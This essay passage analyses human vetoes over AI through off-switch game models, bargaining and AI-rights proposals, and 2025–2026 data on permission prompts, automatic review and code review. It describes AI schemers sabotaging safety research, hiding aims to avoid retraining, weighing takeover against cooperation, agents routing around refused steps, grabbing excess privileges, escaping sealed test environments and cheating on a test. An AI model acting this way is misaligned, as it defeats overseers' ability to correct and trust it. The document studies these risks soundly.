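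In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) looked for a positive reason for an AI to leave its off switch alone. In their game, the AI moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the human; announce its plan and wait for permission; or switch itself off, which is worth zero. The AI tries to do what is best for the human but is unsure what that is, because people cannot write down everything they want.

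Suppose the water system has a new dosing schedule with a 0.6 probability of being worth +2 to people and a 0.4 probability of being worth −2. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4 on average. If the engineer never makes mistakes, she approves the schedule when it is good and refuses it when it is bad, so waiting for her decision is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 on average. The difference of 0.8 is the expected harm that her refusals prevent.

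Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI of this kind never loses by waiting for a faultless human, and gains whenever it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The result depends on the human's answer reflecting what is good for her. If the engineer answered by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth only 0.2, and the AI would do better to act.

Real people are somewhere in between. If the engineer decides wrongly at rate e, she approves a good schedule with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

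1.2(1 − e) − 0.8e = 1.2 − 2e,

which falls below 0.4 once e is above 0.4. The table adds a case in which the AI is surer of itself, and another in which it is equally sure but a mistake would do ten times as much harm.

| What the action is worth to people | Acting at once | Waiting | Waiting pays while e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 (probability 0.6) or −2 (0.4) | 0.4 | 1.2 − 2e | 0.40 |
| +2 (0.95) or −2 (0.05) | 1.8 | 1.9 − 2e | 0.05 |
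| +2 (0.95) or −20 (0.05) | 0.9 | 1.9 − 2.9e | 0.34 |

When the possible gain and loss are equal, the limit on e is the chance that the action is bad. The AI therefore waits for people only if they make fewer mistakes than it would by going ahead. As it gets better at predicting what people want, it has less reason to ask them, even though its aims have not changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car can predict well enough what it should do, and nobody would want it to offer the toddler an off switch.

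The bottom row is more encouraging for a human veto. Where a mistake would be very harmful, waiting is still worthwhile even if the engineer is wrong a third of the time. People also tend to take more care when more is at stake, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include this in their model of human error by making mistakes rarer as the stakes rise. Maggi and Morelli likewise argue for keeping vetoes for exceptional questions.

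The outcome of the game, however, depends on how sure the AI is, and it may be wrong about that. Suppose it believes that the schedule is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the engineer errs 10 per cent of the time. It calculates that waiting is worth 1.7 and acting 1.8, so it acts. People get 0.4 on average, when they would have got 1.0 if it had waited. Designers can't solve this by making the AI as uncertain as possible, because a system with no idea what people want can't pick out anything worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that extra uncertainty does more harm when the AI has more actions to choose from.

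*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg et al., 2017) extended the result to any beliefs the AI might hold and any pattern of human error. A harder problem is that the AI in the original game can learn what people want only from the human's answer, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge. An AI with other ways to learn this might disable the switch, find out for itself and then decide.

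### When the AI knows things people do not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the AI knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. The user's computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only the user knows which. The AI has obtained some code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

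| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user learns nothing about the code from being asked. A user with version 1.0 refuses, because the code is worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2.0 agrees, because it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is then 1. The AI can do better by running the older code without asking, since the worst outcome is a harmless failure, and asking only about the newer code, which might crash the computer. This raises the average payoff to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4. This is the best they can do, so a perfectly helpful AI with a perfectly rational user sometimes acts without asking her.

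Garber and colleagues prove that if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, the AI can always defer without making the expected outcome worse. If the AI knows everything relevant that the human knows, it never needs to ask. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, giving the AI less, or giving them a limited channel for messages can make the AI defer less often. But if the AI could tell the user everything it had seen, she could safely make the decision alone. In the example, she would then approve the code only when it matched her computer, and the average would be 2.

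A veto is therefore worth more when the AI has to explain its proposal as well as announce it. But explanations take time to read, and the game assumes that human answers require no time or effort. Garber and colleagues cite Freedman and Gleave (2022), who show that the original result depends on this assumption. In the second row of the first table, a faultless engineer improves the outcome by only 0.1, so the AI would stop asking if each question reduced the outcome by more than that.

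These models offer little evidence about reassurance, because the AI in them is assumed to share the human's aims, and the user has only its mistakes to worry about. Real users cannot see an AI's aims, so they cannot tell whether it acts without asking because it knows better or because it has different aims. People might sensibly insist on being asked even when letting the AI act would give a higher payoff, accepting 1 instead of 7/4 to find out sooner if its aims are not theirs.

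### When overriding people costs too much

An AI with other aims might still honour a veto if it would lose enough by overriding it. This is the reasoning behind institutional binding, though Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier did not apply their model to AI.

Suppose a system receives 30 hours of computing time a month for its own purposes while it honours refusals, and would lose this permanently by overriding one. Without people's cooperation it could expect 10 hours a month, allowing for the chance that someone catches it and shuts it down. It would therefore lose 20 hours a month by overriding a refusal. If it values each month at 0.9 times the one before, the loss from next month onwards is worth 9 × 20 = 180 hours, and it will accept any refusal if it would gain less than that by overriding it.

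| What the AI could get alone, per month | What it loses by a break, per month | Largest refusal it will accept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 180 |
| 20 | 10 | 90 |
| 25 | 5 | 45 |
| 30 | 0 | 0 |

The veto weakens gradually as the AI's prospects without people improve. When the AI could get 25 hours a month alone, it still prefers the arrangement to a break, but it will override any refusal that would make it lose more than 45 hours. People would lose their veto over the largest questions first, so the AI's record of obedience on small ones could mislead them. To restore the limit to 180 hours, they would have to raise the AI's allowance from 30 to 45 hours a month. The allowance has to rise by the same amount as what the AI could get alone.

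The closest published argument is in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein. They argue that what matters is whether an AI expects more from disempowering people than from continuing to cooperate with them, not whether it could win. In one example, a conflict would destroy 20 per cent of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side's expected share from fighting is therefore 40 per cent of the original resources, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that.

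If the AI's chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, it would expect to get 72 per cent from fighting and people would expect 8 per cent. A peaceful division would still be possible, but people could keep at most 28 per cent. Cooperation can therefore last while its terms get steadily worse for the weaker side, as they do for Norland's neighbours when Norland's threat to leave becomes more credible.

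Salib and Goldstein are fairly optimistic about how long an AI would keep needing people. An AI might do every job better than a person and still gain by trading with people. If an hour of its time is worth $1,000 when it designs drugs, it should pay a technician to maintain its servers, even if the technician takes ten times as long. They accept that this reasoning fails if the AI has enough time and computing power to do everything itself, or if people use up something it is short of, such as energy.

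They also suggest ways to keep conflict unattractive to an AI. An off switch that only sometimes works could be enough. If an AI would get 100 by taking over, 40 by cooperating and nothing if it were stopped, a switch with more than a 60 per cent chance of stopping it would make cooperating the better choice. Another proposal is a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which might hurt an AI much more than it hurt people.

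### Promises to an AI

An AI also needs assurance from people. Under present law, an AI is the property of the company that made it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a company that finds its AI's aims partly differ from its own will want to switch it off or retrain it, because a replacement with closer aims is worth more. If the AI expects this whatever it does, it gains nothing by honouring a human veto. The threat of punishment would not deter it either, because it already expects to be switched off or retrained.

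They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. If people and the AI leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If one attacks and the other does not, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if neither had.

One remedy would be a law that forbids people to delete an AI but lets them put it to work. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an obedient AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting, and people get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But the result is fragile. If a lone attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have to hand over more than 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. They would then keep less than 2,999, so they would do better to leave the AI alone, and it could then attack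 them.

It would also be hard to trust such a law to last. People give up whatever the law grants the AI, so they will be tempted to repeal it. They will be more tempted if they expect the AI to grow stronger, because they may prefer to act while they still can. They are in the same position as Norland over the steel tariff.

Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the bargain. No court could enforce a contract not to fight, because the courts might not survive a breach. But each small trade leaves both sides better off, and Salib and Goldstein argue that the prospect of many more would make peace worth more to both sides than winning a war.

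They illustrate this with a game of three rounds. Cooperation earns each side 4 a round, or 12 in all, while attacking a peaceful partner earns 10. However, they assume that the 10 replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. If it could keep its earlier gains, it would do best to cooperate twice and attack in the last round, earning 18. This problem disappears if the trade has no fixed end and both sides care enough about the future. At a discount factor of 0.9, cooperating for ever is worth 40, but at 0.5 it is worth only 8, less than the 10 from attacking. A company that replaces its models every few months leaves each model little future to lose, unless the model also cares about what its successors will get.

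Contracts with AIs would let the law penalize them for ignoring a human veto, though contracts would not themselves give people that veto. Salib and Goldstein suggest forbidding AIs to improve their own capabilities without human oversight. An AI that owned property and earned money could lose both if it broke this rule.

Salib and Goldstein recognise that an AI that can own property might buy computers, weapons or political influence, and so improve its prospects without people. In the earlier example, raising the allowance from 30 to 45 hours achieves nothing if the AI uses the extra 15 to raise what it could get alone by the same amount. Salib and Goldstein would therefore restrict how AIs could use their wealth and require AIs to disclose how they use their computing power. They also think granting these rights is much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, because they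 expect a conflict without the rights. That conclusion depends heavily on the prisoner's dilemma they start from. If people could reliably control such systems, or build them to share human aims, there would be less to gain from the bargain.

### Deals while people are still stronger

In *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 Redwood Research post, Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris note that a very powerful AI might ignore an offer and take what it wanted, so they would rather approach weaker systems first. A schemer is an AI that works against its developers while appearing to cooperate, and they call it early if it has at most about a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future.

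Their scenario is set in 2028. An AI has aims of its own but is too weak to seize power, so it mostly does what its developers ask but occasionally sabotages safety research. Nine months later, a stronger model replaces it and leads to an AI takeover. The developers might have prevented the takeover by paying the weaker system to reveal its aims, stop the sabotage and report the security flaws it had found.

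The weaker system could have good reason to accept. Its developers will soon replace it, and the next model may not share its aims. It cannot bargain with a model that does not exist yet, but it can already negotiate with people. It may also want something cheap, such as a donation to animal welfare.

The post uses Fearon's explanations for war to explain why such a deal might fail. Both sides have private information, and revealing it is particularly risky for the AI because people can remember what it told them, while the AI by default forgets the conversation. The two sides might also want things that neither can divide or give up, though the post considers this rare. It identifies the main obstacle as people's possible inability to make a believable promise to pay.

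A larger offer can make up for some of this doubt. If the AI could get 5 by refusing and thinks there is an even chance that people will keep their promise, they have to offer more than 10. But an implausibly generous offer is itself suspicious. Developers also train and test AIs on invented facts and situations, so an AI has grounds to think the whole offer is a test.

Redwood Research suggests a foundation whose trustees would hold the money and represent the AI's interests, so that the AI would not have to trust the company that built it. Much of the payment would come only after people had better tools to check whether the AI had kept the agreement. The delay would also give the AI a stake in people remaining in control, since a successor AI that took over might not pay. A later post, *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, prefers deals that both sides can complete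 and verify soon, so that nobody has to rely on long-term human promises.

Short deals are easier to believe, but they give the AI nothing to lose once they are complete. Deferred payment binds it for longer, provided it trusts the trustees to pay. Both arrangements could warn people early that a later, stronger system might not respect a veto, though neither gives them a veto over that system. The warning may be very useful, because people otherwise have to infer an AI's aims from behaviour that it may be adjusting for an audience.

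### How far the comparison with Europe goes

Weaker states could refuse to join. The Dutch threatened to leave the coal and steel talks, and Norway has stayed out of the EU. A company can also decide not to build or use an AI, but most of the people a powerful system would affect take no part in that decision. Salib and Goldstein point out that a company benefits from shutting down a misaligned AI, while other people bear most of the risk that the AI will retaliate. A veto held by the company's own staff reassures the public only if the public trusts the company. The small states of the 1960s depended on the Commission's independence in much the same way.

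States also had resources of their own to fall back on. If the customs union collapsed, Estmark would still have its own government, police and courts, and Denmark used its legal control of Greenland when its NATO veto was no help. People have similarly strong resources today. They own the computers, power stations and chip factories, and the police would support a company trying to shut a system down. But people who lost a serious conflict with an AI might also lose control of these resources, unlike a state that leaves a union and keeps its courts.

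Stronger states also needed their weaker partners. German manufacturers wanted customers in neighbouring countries, and trade tied these countries more closely together as Germany grew richer. An AI's dependence on people could instead shrink as machines learn to do more jobs. Comparative advantage gives some reason to expect trade to continue, but it implies only that people's work will have some price, which might be low.

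The starting point also differs, because most of the weaker partners in the European cases were asking for a say they did not yet have, while people already have a veto over AI and fear losing it. Their position is closer to that of France in 1950, which sought a common authority over German coal and steel before Germany recovered. They also resemble the EU members who want safeguards in Montenegro's accession treaty because its next government may behave differently from the current one. Similarly, good behaviour by one AI model is weak evidence about the next if their training differs. But unlike Montenegro, which does not help draft the safeguards, an AI that writes software for its developer might help write the program that enforces the veto.

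People do have an advantage that no European government had, because they build the other party. France could limit German steel output, but it could not train Germany to share its aims. The off-switch game is about an AI that wants what people want, and if developers could reliably build one, people would depend much less on exit costs. For now, the power to train an AI also makes its behaviour harder to interpret, because if developers retrain any system that reveals unwelcome aims, a system that has them does better to hide them.

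It is hard to test whether a capable AI would obey a veto when it had something to lose by obeying. By contrast, Washington bargained for almost two years when Turkey and Hungary held up Sweden's entry into NATO, and its allies could see what it was losing by the delay. An AI that accepts a refusal during a trial may share people's aims, or it may be too weak to gain by doing anything else. To find out which, people would have to put it where it could gain by overriding them, which is the situation the veto is meant to prevent.

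### A voice for the AI

In most respects the AI is still the weaker partner, since its developer can retrain, restrict or delete it. If AIs come to have interests that matter morally, they might need some protection from people. Salib and Goldstein set that possibility aside and ask only whether giving AIs particular rights would make people safer.

Salib and Goldstein reach no firm conclusion on whether AIs should have votes. If politics is mainly about dividing public money, giving AIs votes would transfer wealth to them from people, who would be tempted to take the votes back. If votes instead protect other rights, an AI without them might fear that a later government would tax away everything it earned. But governments seldom tax foreign companies that heavily, even though those companies cannot vote, because the governments would lose the trade. Norway's firms sell to the EU on much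 the same basis. Salib and Goldstein are more confident that giving AIs rights to privacy, unsupervised self-improvement and unlimited copying would make people less safe.

They would grant contract and property rights early, while AIs are still weak. People could then take the whole value of an AI's work, so sharing it would be a costly sign that they meant to cooperate. This resembles Ikenberry's strategic restraint and has the same weakness, because people would have to keep their promise during the years when breaking it was easiest.

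Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has offered its models a limited voice. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine a model's behavior) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences about later models. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more help for users who had grown attached to a particular model. Anthropic then wrote a procedure and published some guidance for users.

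In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a long statement of how it wants Claude to think and behave. The company commits to explaining its reasoning to Claude, developing ways for Claude to register disagreement, seeking Claude's views on major decisions that affect it, and giving it more autonomy as trust grows. Claude may refuse work it considers wrong, but Anthropic asks it not to deceive people, sabotage their work, or resist being retrained or shut down. Some Claude models have also had a very small right of exit since August 2025, when they became able to end conversations with persistently abusive users.

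Most of this amounts to consultation by the standards of international organisations. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it was not committing to act on the preferences it recorded. Claude's right to refuse a task goes further, but it covers only Claude's own actions and gives it no say over its retraining. No outside body enforces any of these promises on a model's behalf, whereas the trustees in Redwood Research's proposal would. Anthropic's promise to store old weights is fairly easy to believe because storage costs the company little, but for the same reason it gives little indication of what Anthropic would do for a model whose wishes were expensive.

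## Human approval of AI actions in practice, 2025 and 2026

People already hold vetoes over AI systems at several levels, from a single command to the release of a model. Since 2025, AI companies and academic researchers have measured how people use some of these vetoes. Most of the evidence is about coding agents, AI systems that write programs, run commands and change files on a user's computer.

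| What needs human consent | Who can refuse | Who can remove the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| A single action by an agent | The user | The user, the user's employer or the AI company |
| Finished work, such as a change to a program | A colleague who reviews it | The employer |
| Training or releasing a model | The AI company's managers | The same managers |
| Continued use of a high-risk system in the EU, from December 2027 | Staff of the organisation that uses it | EU legislators |

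### Permission prompts

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, normally works inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the sandbox limits which files Codex can change and whether it can reach the network. Codex has to ask before it goes outside these limits, and the user can approve one action or every action of that type for the session. Until August 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings.

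Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. A perfectly careful user would do the same if 97 commands in 100 were harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do use a veto when the question concerns the task as a whole.

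Many users also choose to skip approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all prompts.

People choose to approve fewer actions individually as they gain experience with an AI agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed Claude Code sessions of people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time, while those with 750 sessions used it more than 40 per cent of the time. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the work Claude does between starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new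 users.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it and stepping in. That is plausible, but an interruption protects people less than a prompt does, because a prompt holds up the action until someone answers, while an automatically approved action goes ahead unless someone objects in time. NATO's silence procedure also lets a proposal pass unless someone objects, but it gives governments more time to do so. Half of Claude's turns last less than about 45 seconds, and by January 2026 the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes.

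Most interruptions were probably not vetoes. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted Claude to give it missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent). The next most common reason was that Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). Claude also stopped by itself to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic warns that Claude may not have stopped at the right moments.

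Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. About 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Human involvement was less common on the most complex tasks (67 per cent) than on the simplest (87 per cent). Claude made these classifications, and Anthropic could not see any checks that customers made later.

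People may also intervene less because less goes wrong. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Judging whether people are giving up a useful veto requires knowing whether they would have caught the dangerous actions.

### Whether people notice a dangerous request

Anthropic tested human approval of AI actions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

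An automatic check, in which another AI model reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers blocked only six that it allowed, so adding human review would have raised the total only to 943. In the off-switch game, asking a person helps only while that person makes fewer mistakes than the AI would, and these testers approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands.

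But the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was defending a decision to make automatic approval the default. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant approval requests tire people and don't produce safe behaviour, but notes that the automatic check still missed 11 per cent of the dangerous commands.

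Data from real use give some support to Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

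People may also approve dangerous actions because the approval prompt tells them too little. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks harmless, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains more than the totals.

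Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 volunteers and gave each of them 12 requests to judge, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer saw one of four versions of the prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
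| The user's original instructions and a log of every step as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People approved less than half as many unsafe requests with the fullest information as with the short description. This fits Garber and colleagues' result that a veto is worth more when the AI can share its information with the person. But a programmer who answered 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on them with the fullest information, compared with 27 minutes with the short description.

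The study is exploratory, with only 20 people for each version. The benefit of rearranging the facts is uncertain, since the range of plausible effects includes zero. The volunteers also had more reason than usual to be suspicious, because half of what they saw was unsafe. In ordinary use dangerous requests are rare, and Anthropic's testers did worse the longer they went without seeing one.

### Automatic approval

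AI companies have responded mostly by asking people less often. In April 2026 OpenAI introduced a separate agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that sessions with this agent stop for human approval about 200 times less often. In their example of 10,000 actions, 720 would have needed a person's consent under the old system. The reviewing agent approves 713 of these and refuses seven. Codex finds another way to proceed after four refusals and asks the user about the other three.

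Anthropic made its automatic check the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans from 14 August. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back to manual approval, and Claude Code does so automatically if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

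Judging by the experiments, this probably makes ordinary accidents less likely. It protects much less against an AI with aims of its own. Trębacz and colleagues say that OpenAI's reviewing agent should not count as protection against a model that strategically hides its intent. The agent and its reviewer also come from the same company, so they may make some of the same mistakes.

### Reviewing finished work

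People can also veto an agent's work after it has finished. In most software companies, a programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a colleague reviews it before it becomes part of the shared program. The reviewer has more time than someone answering an approval prompt and can see the whole change.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average developer submitted 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The paper attributes only part of this 2.09-fold increase to AI. Its main estimate is that AI use multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46.

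The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers only to 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many to handle:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, the number of changes that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, but the total number of changes grew faster. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, while approving twice as many without comment.

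Software quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed roughly flat, and bug fixes did not become unusually common after AI-written changes. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss faults that take longer to appear. The company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit spending on it, so other companies may have moved more slowly.

Reviewers who do check an AI's work may still miss faults in it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic tests did not detect. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the code at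 four or five out of five.

Advanced programmers caught 57 per cent of the hidden faults and beginners 17 per cent, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the fault and 5.8 on those where they missed it. They also caught more faults in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36), after seeing how their earlier work had turned out.

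A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the task just before had failed its tests, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These numbers are small, but they suggest a problem for any veto meant for rare emergencies, because the more reliable an agent becomes, the longer its overseers go without seeing a failure that might prompt them to check.

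This matters most inside the AI companies, where agents help build the next models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its research and development. When Claude "leads", a person still supervises and approves the output but does not have to understand it. Bodkin and colleagues also studied leading open-source AI projects and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as the amount of code grew.

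### When agents go beyond their limits

When a user refuses a permission prompt, the agent usually continues with the same task, so the refusal doesn't preserve the status quo as a treaty veto does. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another path after a refusal. This is often useful, for example when a user refuses access to a confidential file and the agent can finish without it. But if the user objected to the purpose of an action rather than to that particular step, the agent may still achieve the purpose another way. EU governments did something similar when they kept Russian reserves frozen under an article that did not require Hungary's consent.

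The study also observes that an agent can respect every permission and still do more than the user asked. In an example from Anthropic, one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records. Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and the automatic check blocked it.

More serious cases, which the AI companies involved had not intended, came to light in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from test environments meant to be sealed and then entered outside organisations' systems.

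These incidents show that capable agents sometimes cross limits people set in advance, but not what an agent would do after a person directly refused its request, because nobody at Hugging Face or the other organisations had a chance to refuse. Their position was more like Denmark's when Washington threatened Greenland, since their consent was never part of the procedure.

People did veto the release of a model. The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is good evidence that managers will sometimes block a release even when doing so hurts their business, because OpenAI was giving up a new product in a very competitive market.

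OpenAI's managers could still change their minds, and no outsider had a right to decide. A company that shelves a release also still has the model. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, and some of the 2026 incidents involved models that the public could not use. A veto over release therefore protects customers better than it protects anyone a company's internal tests might harm.

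### Who can withdraw the veto

Most of these vetoes last only as long as an AI company or an employer wants them to. Anthropic changed the default for permission prompts unilaterally, and an employer can make the default stricter or looser for its staff. The company that He and colleagues studied began approving some pull requests automatically once its reviewers could not keep up.

A company can withdraw a promise about training in the same way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles dangerous capabilities, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge from a new version in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

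The change has a reasonable defense, since a company that stops while others continue may lose ground to less careful rivals without making anyone safer. The original pledge may have been hard to believe for the same reason. But the public had no part in the decision, and the pledge lapsed when competition gave Anthropic a strong motive to continue, which is when people would need it most. Estmark faces the same commitment problem over Norland's steel tariff. By contrast, all 27 EU governments would have to agree before any of them lost its veto over foreign policy.

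Outside evaluators could make such promises easier to check. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. According to Tom's Guide, Anthropic says the evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, question staff and examine how the company builds and releases models. The first evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. Anthropic will pay for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

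The evaluators' right to publish is also uncertain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* found that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared revealing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text, and that evaluators can disclose any major redactions.

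In some cases, the AI company can veto its evaluator's report. The press accounts describe rights to observe, ask questions and publish, but mention no right to stop a training run or a release. The evaluators' role is therefore much closer to consultation than to a veto. If they are free to report bad news, publication could still harm a company that ignored them, as the threat of small states leaving harmed the larger members of the International Monetary Fund.

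OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

The US government has not given outsiders a veto either. On 29 September, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord at the White House. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the accord's steps as voluntary. The companies pledged to monitor whether their systems follow human intentions and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. Breaking the pledge would harm a company's reputation, but the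 accord gives the auditor no power to stop the company.

Evaluators may also be unable to tell when they should object. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative about situations outside the test. Kumari writes in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that most of the testing still took place inside the AI companies in November.

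Bodkin and colleagues propose giving outsiders more power through "comprehension audits". An independent auditor would select a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain it without help from an AI. If they could not, they would have to stop that work, and any release that depended on it, until they could. Repeated failures would suspend the whole unit's authority to release anything. The contributors could appeal. The audits would give outsiders a real right to block work, and would also test whether the people approving it understood it. But a company that adopted the audits voluntarily could abandon them, as Anthropic abandoned its pledge to pause.

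### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Human oversight is harder for an AI company to withdraw when the law requires it. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, scoring credit and running critical infrastructure, so the law would probably cover an AI that controlled a city's water supply. It would not normally cover a coding agent.

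Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, though Bodkin and colleagues observe that the law doesn't specify how well. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and to stop it safely. In most cases they can intervene, but the system does not need their consent before each action. The article comes closer to a veto for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

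The overseers work for the organisation that uses the system, so a job applicant or a borrower depends on them to use their power to stop it. Article 14 also requires that overseers can stay aware of their tendency to rely too much on a machine. The experiments suggest this will be difficult, since people often missed faults while feeling confident that they had checked.

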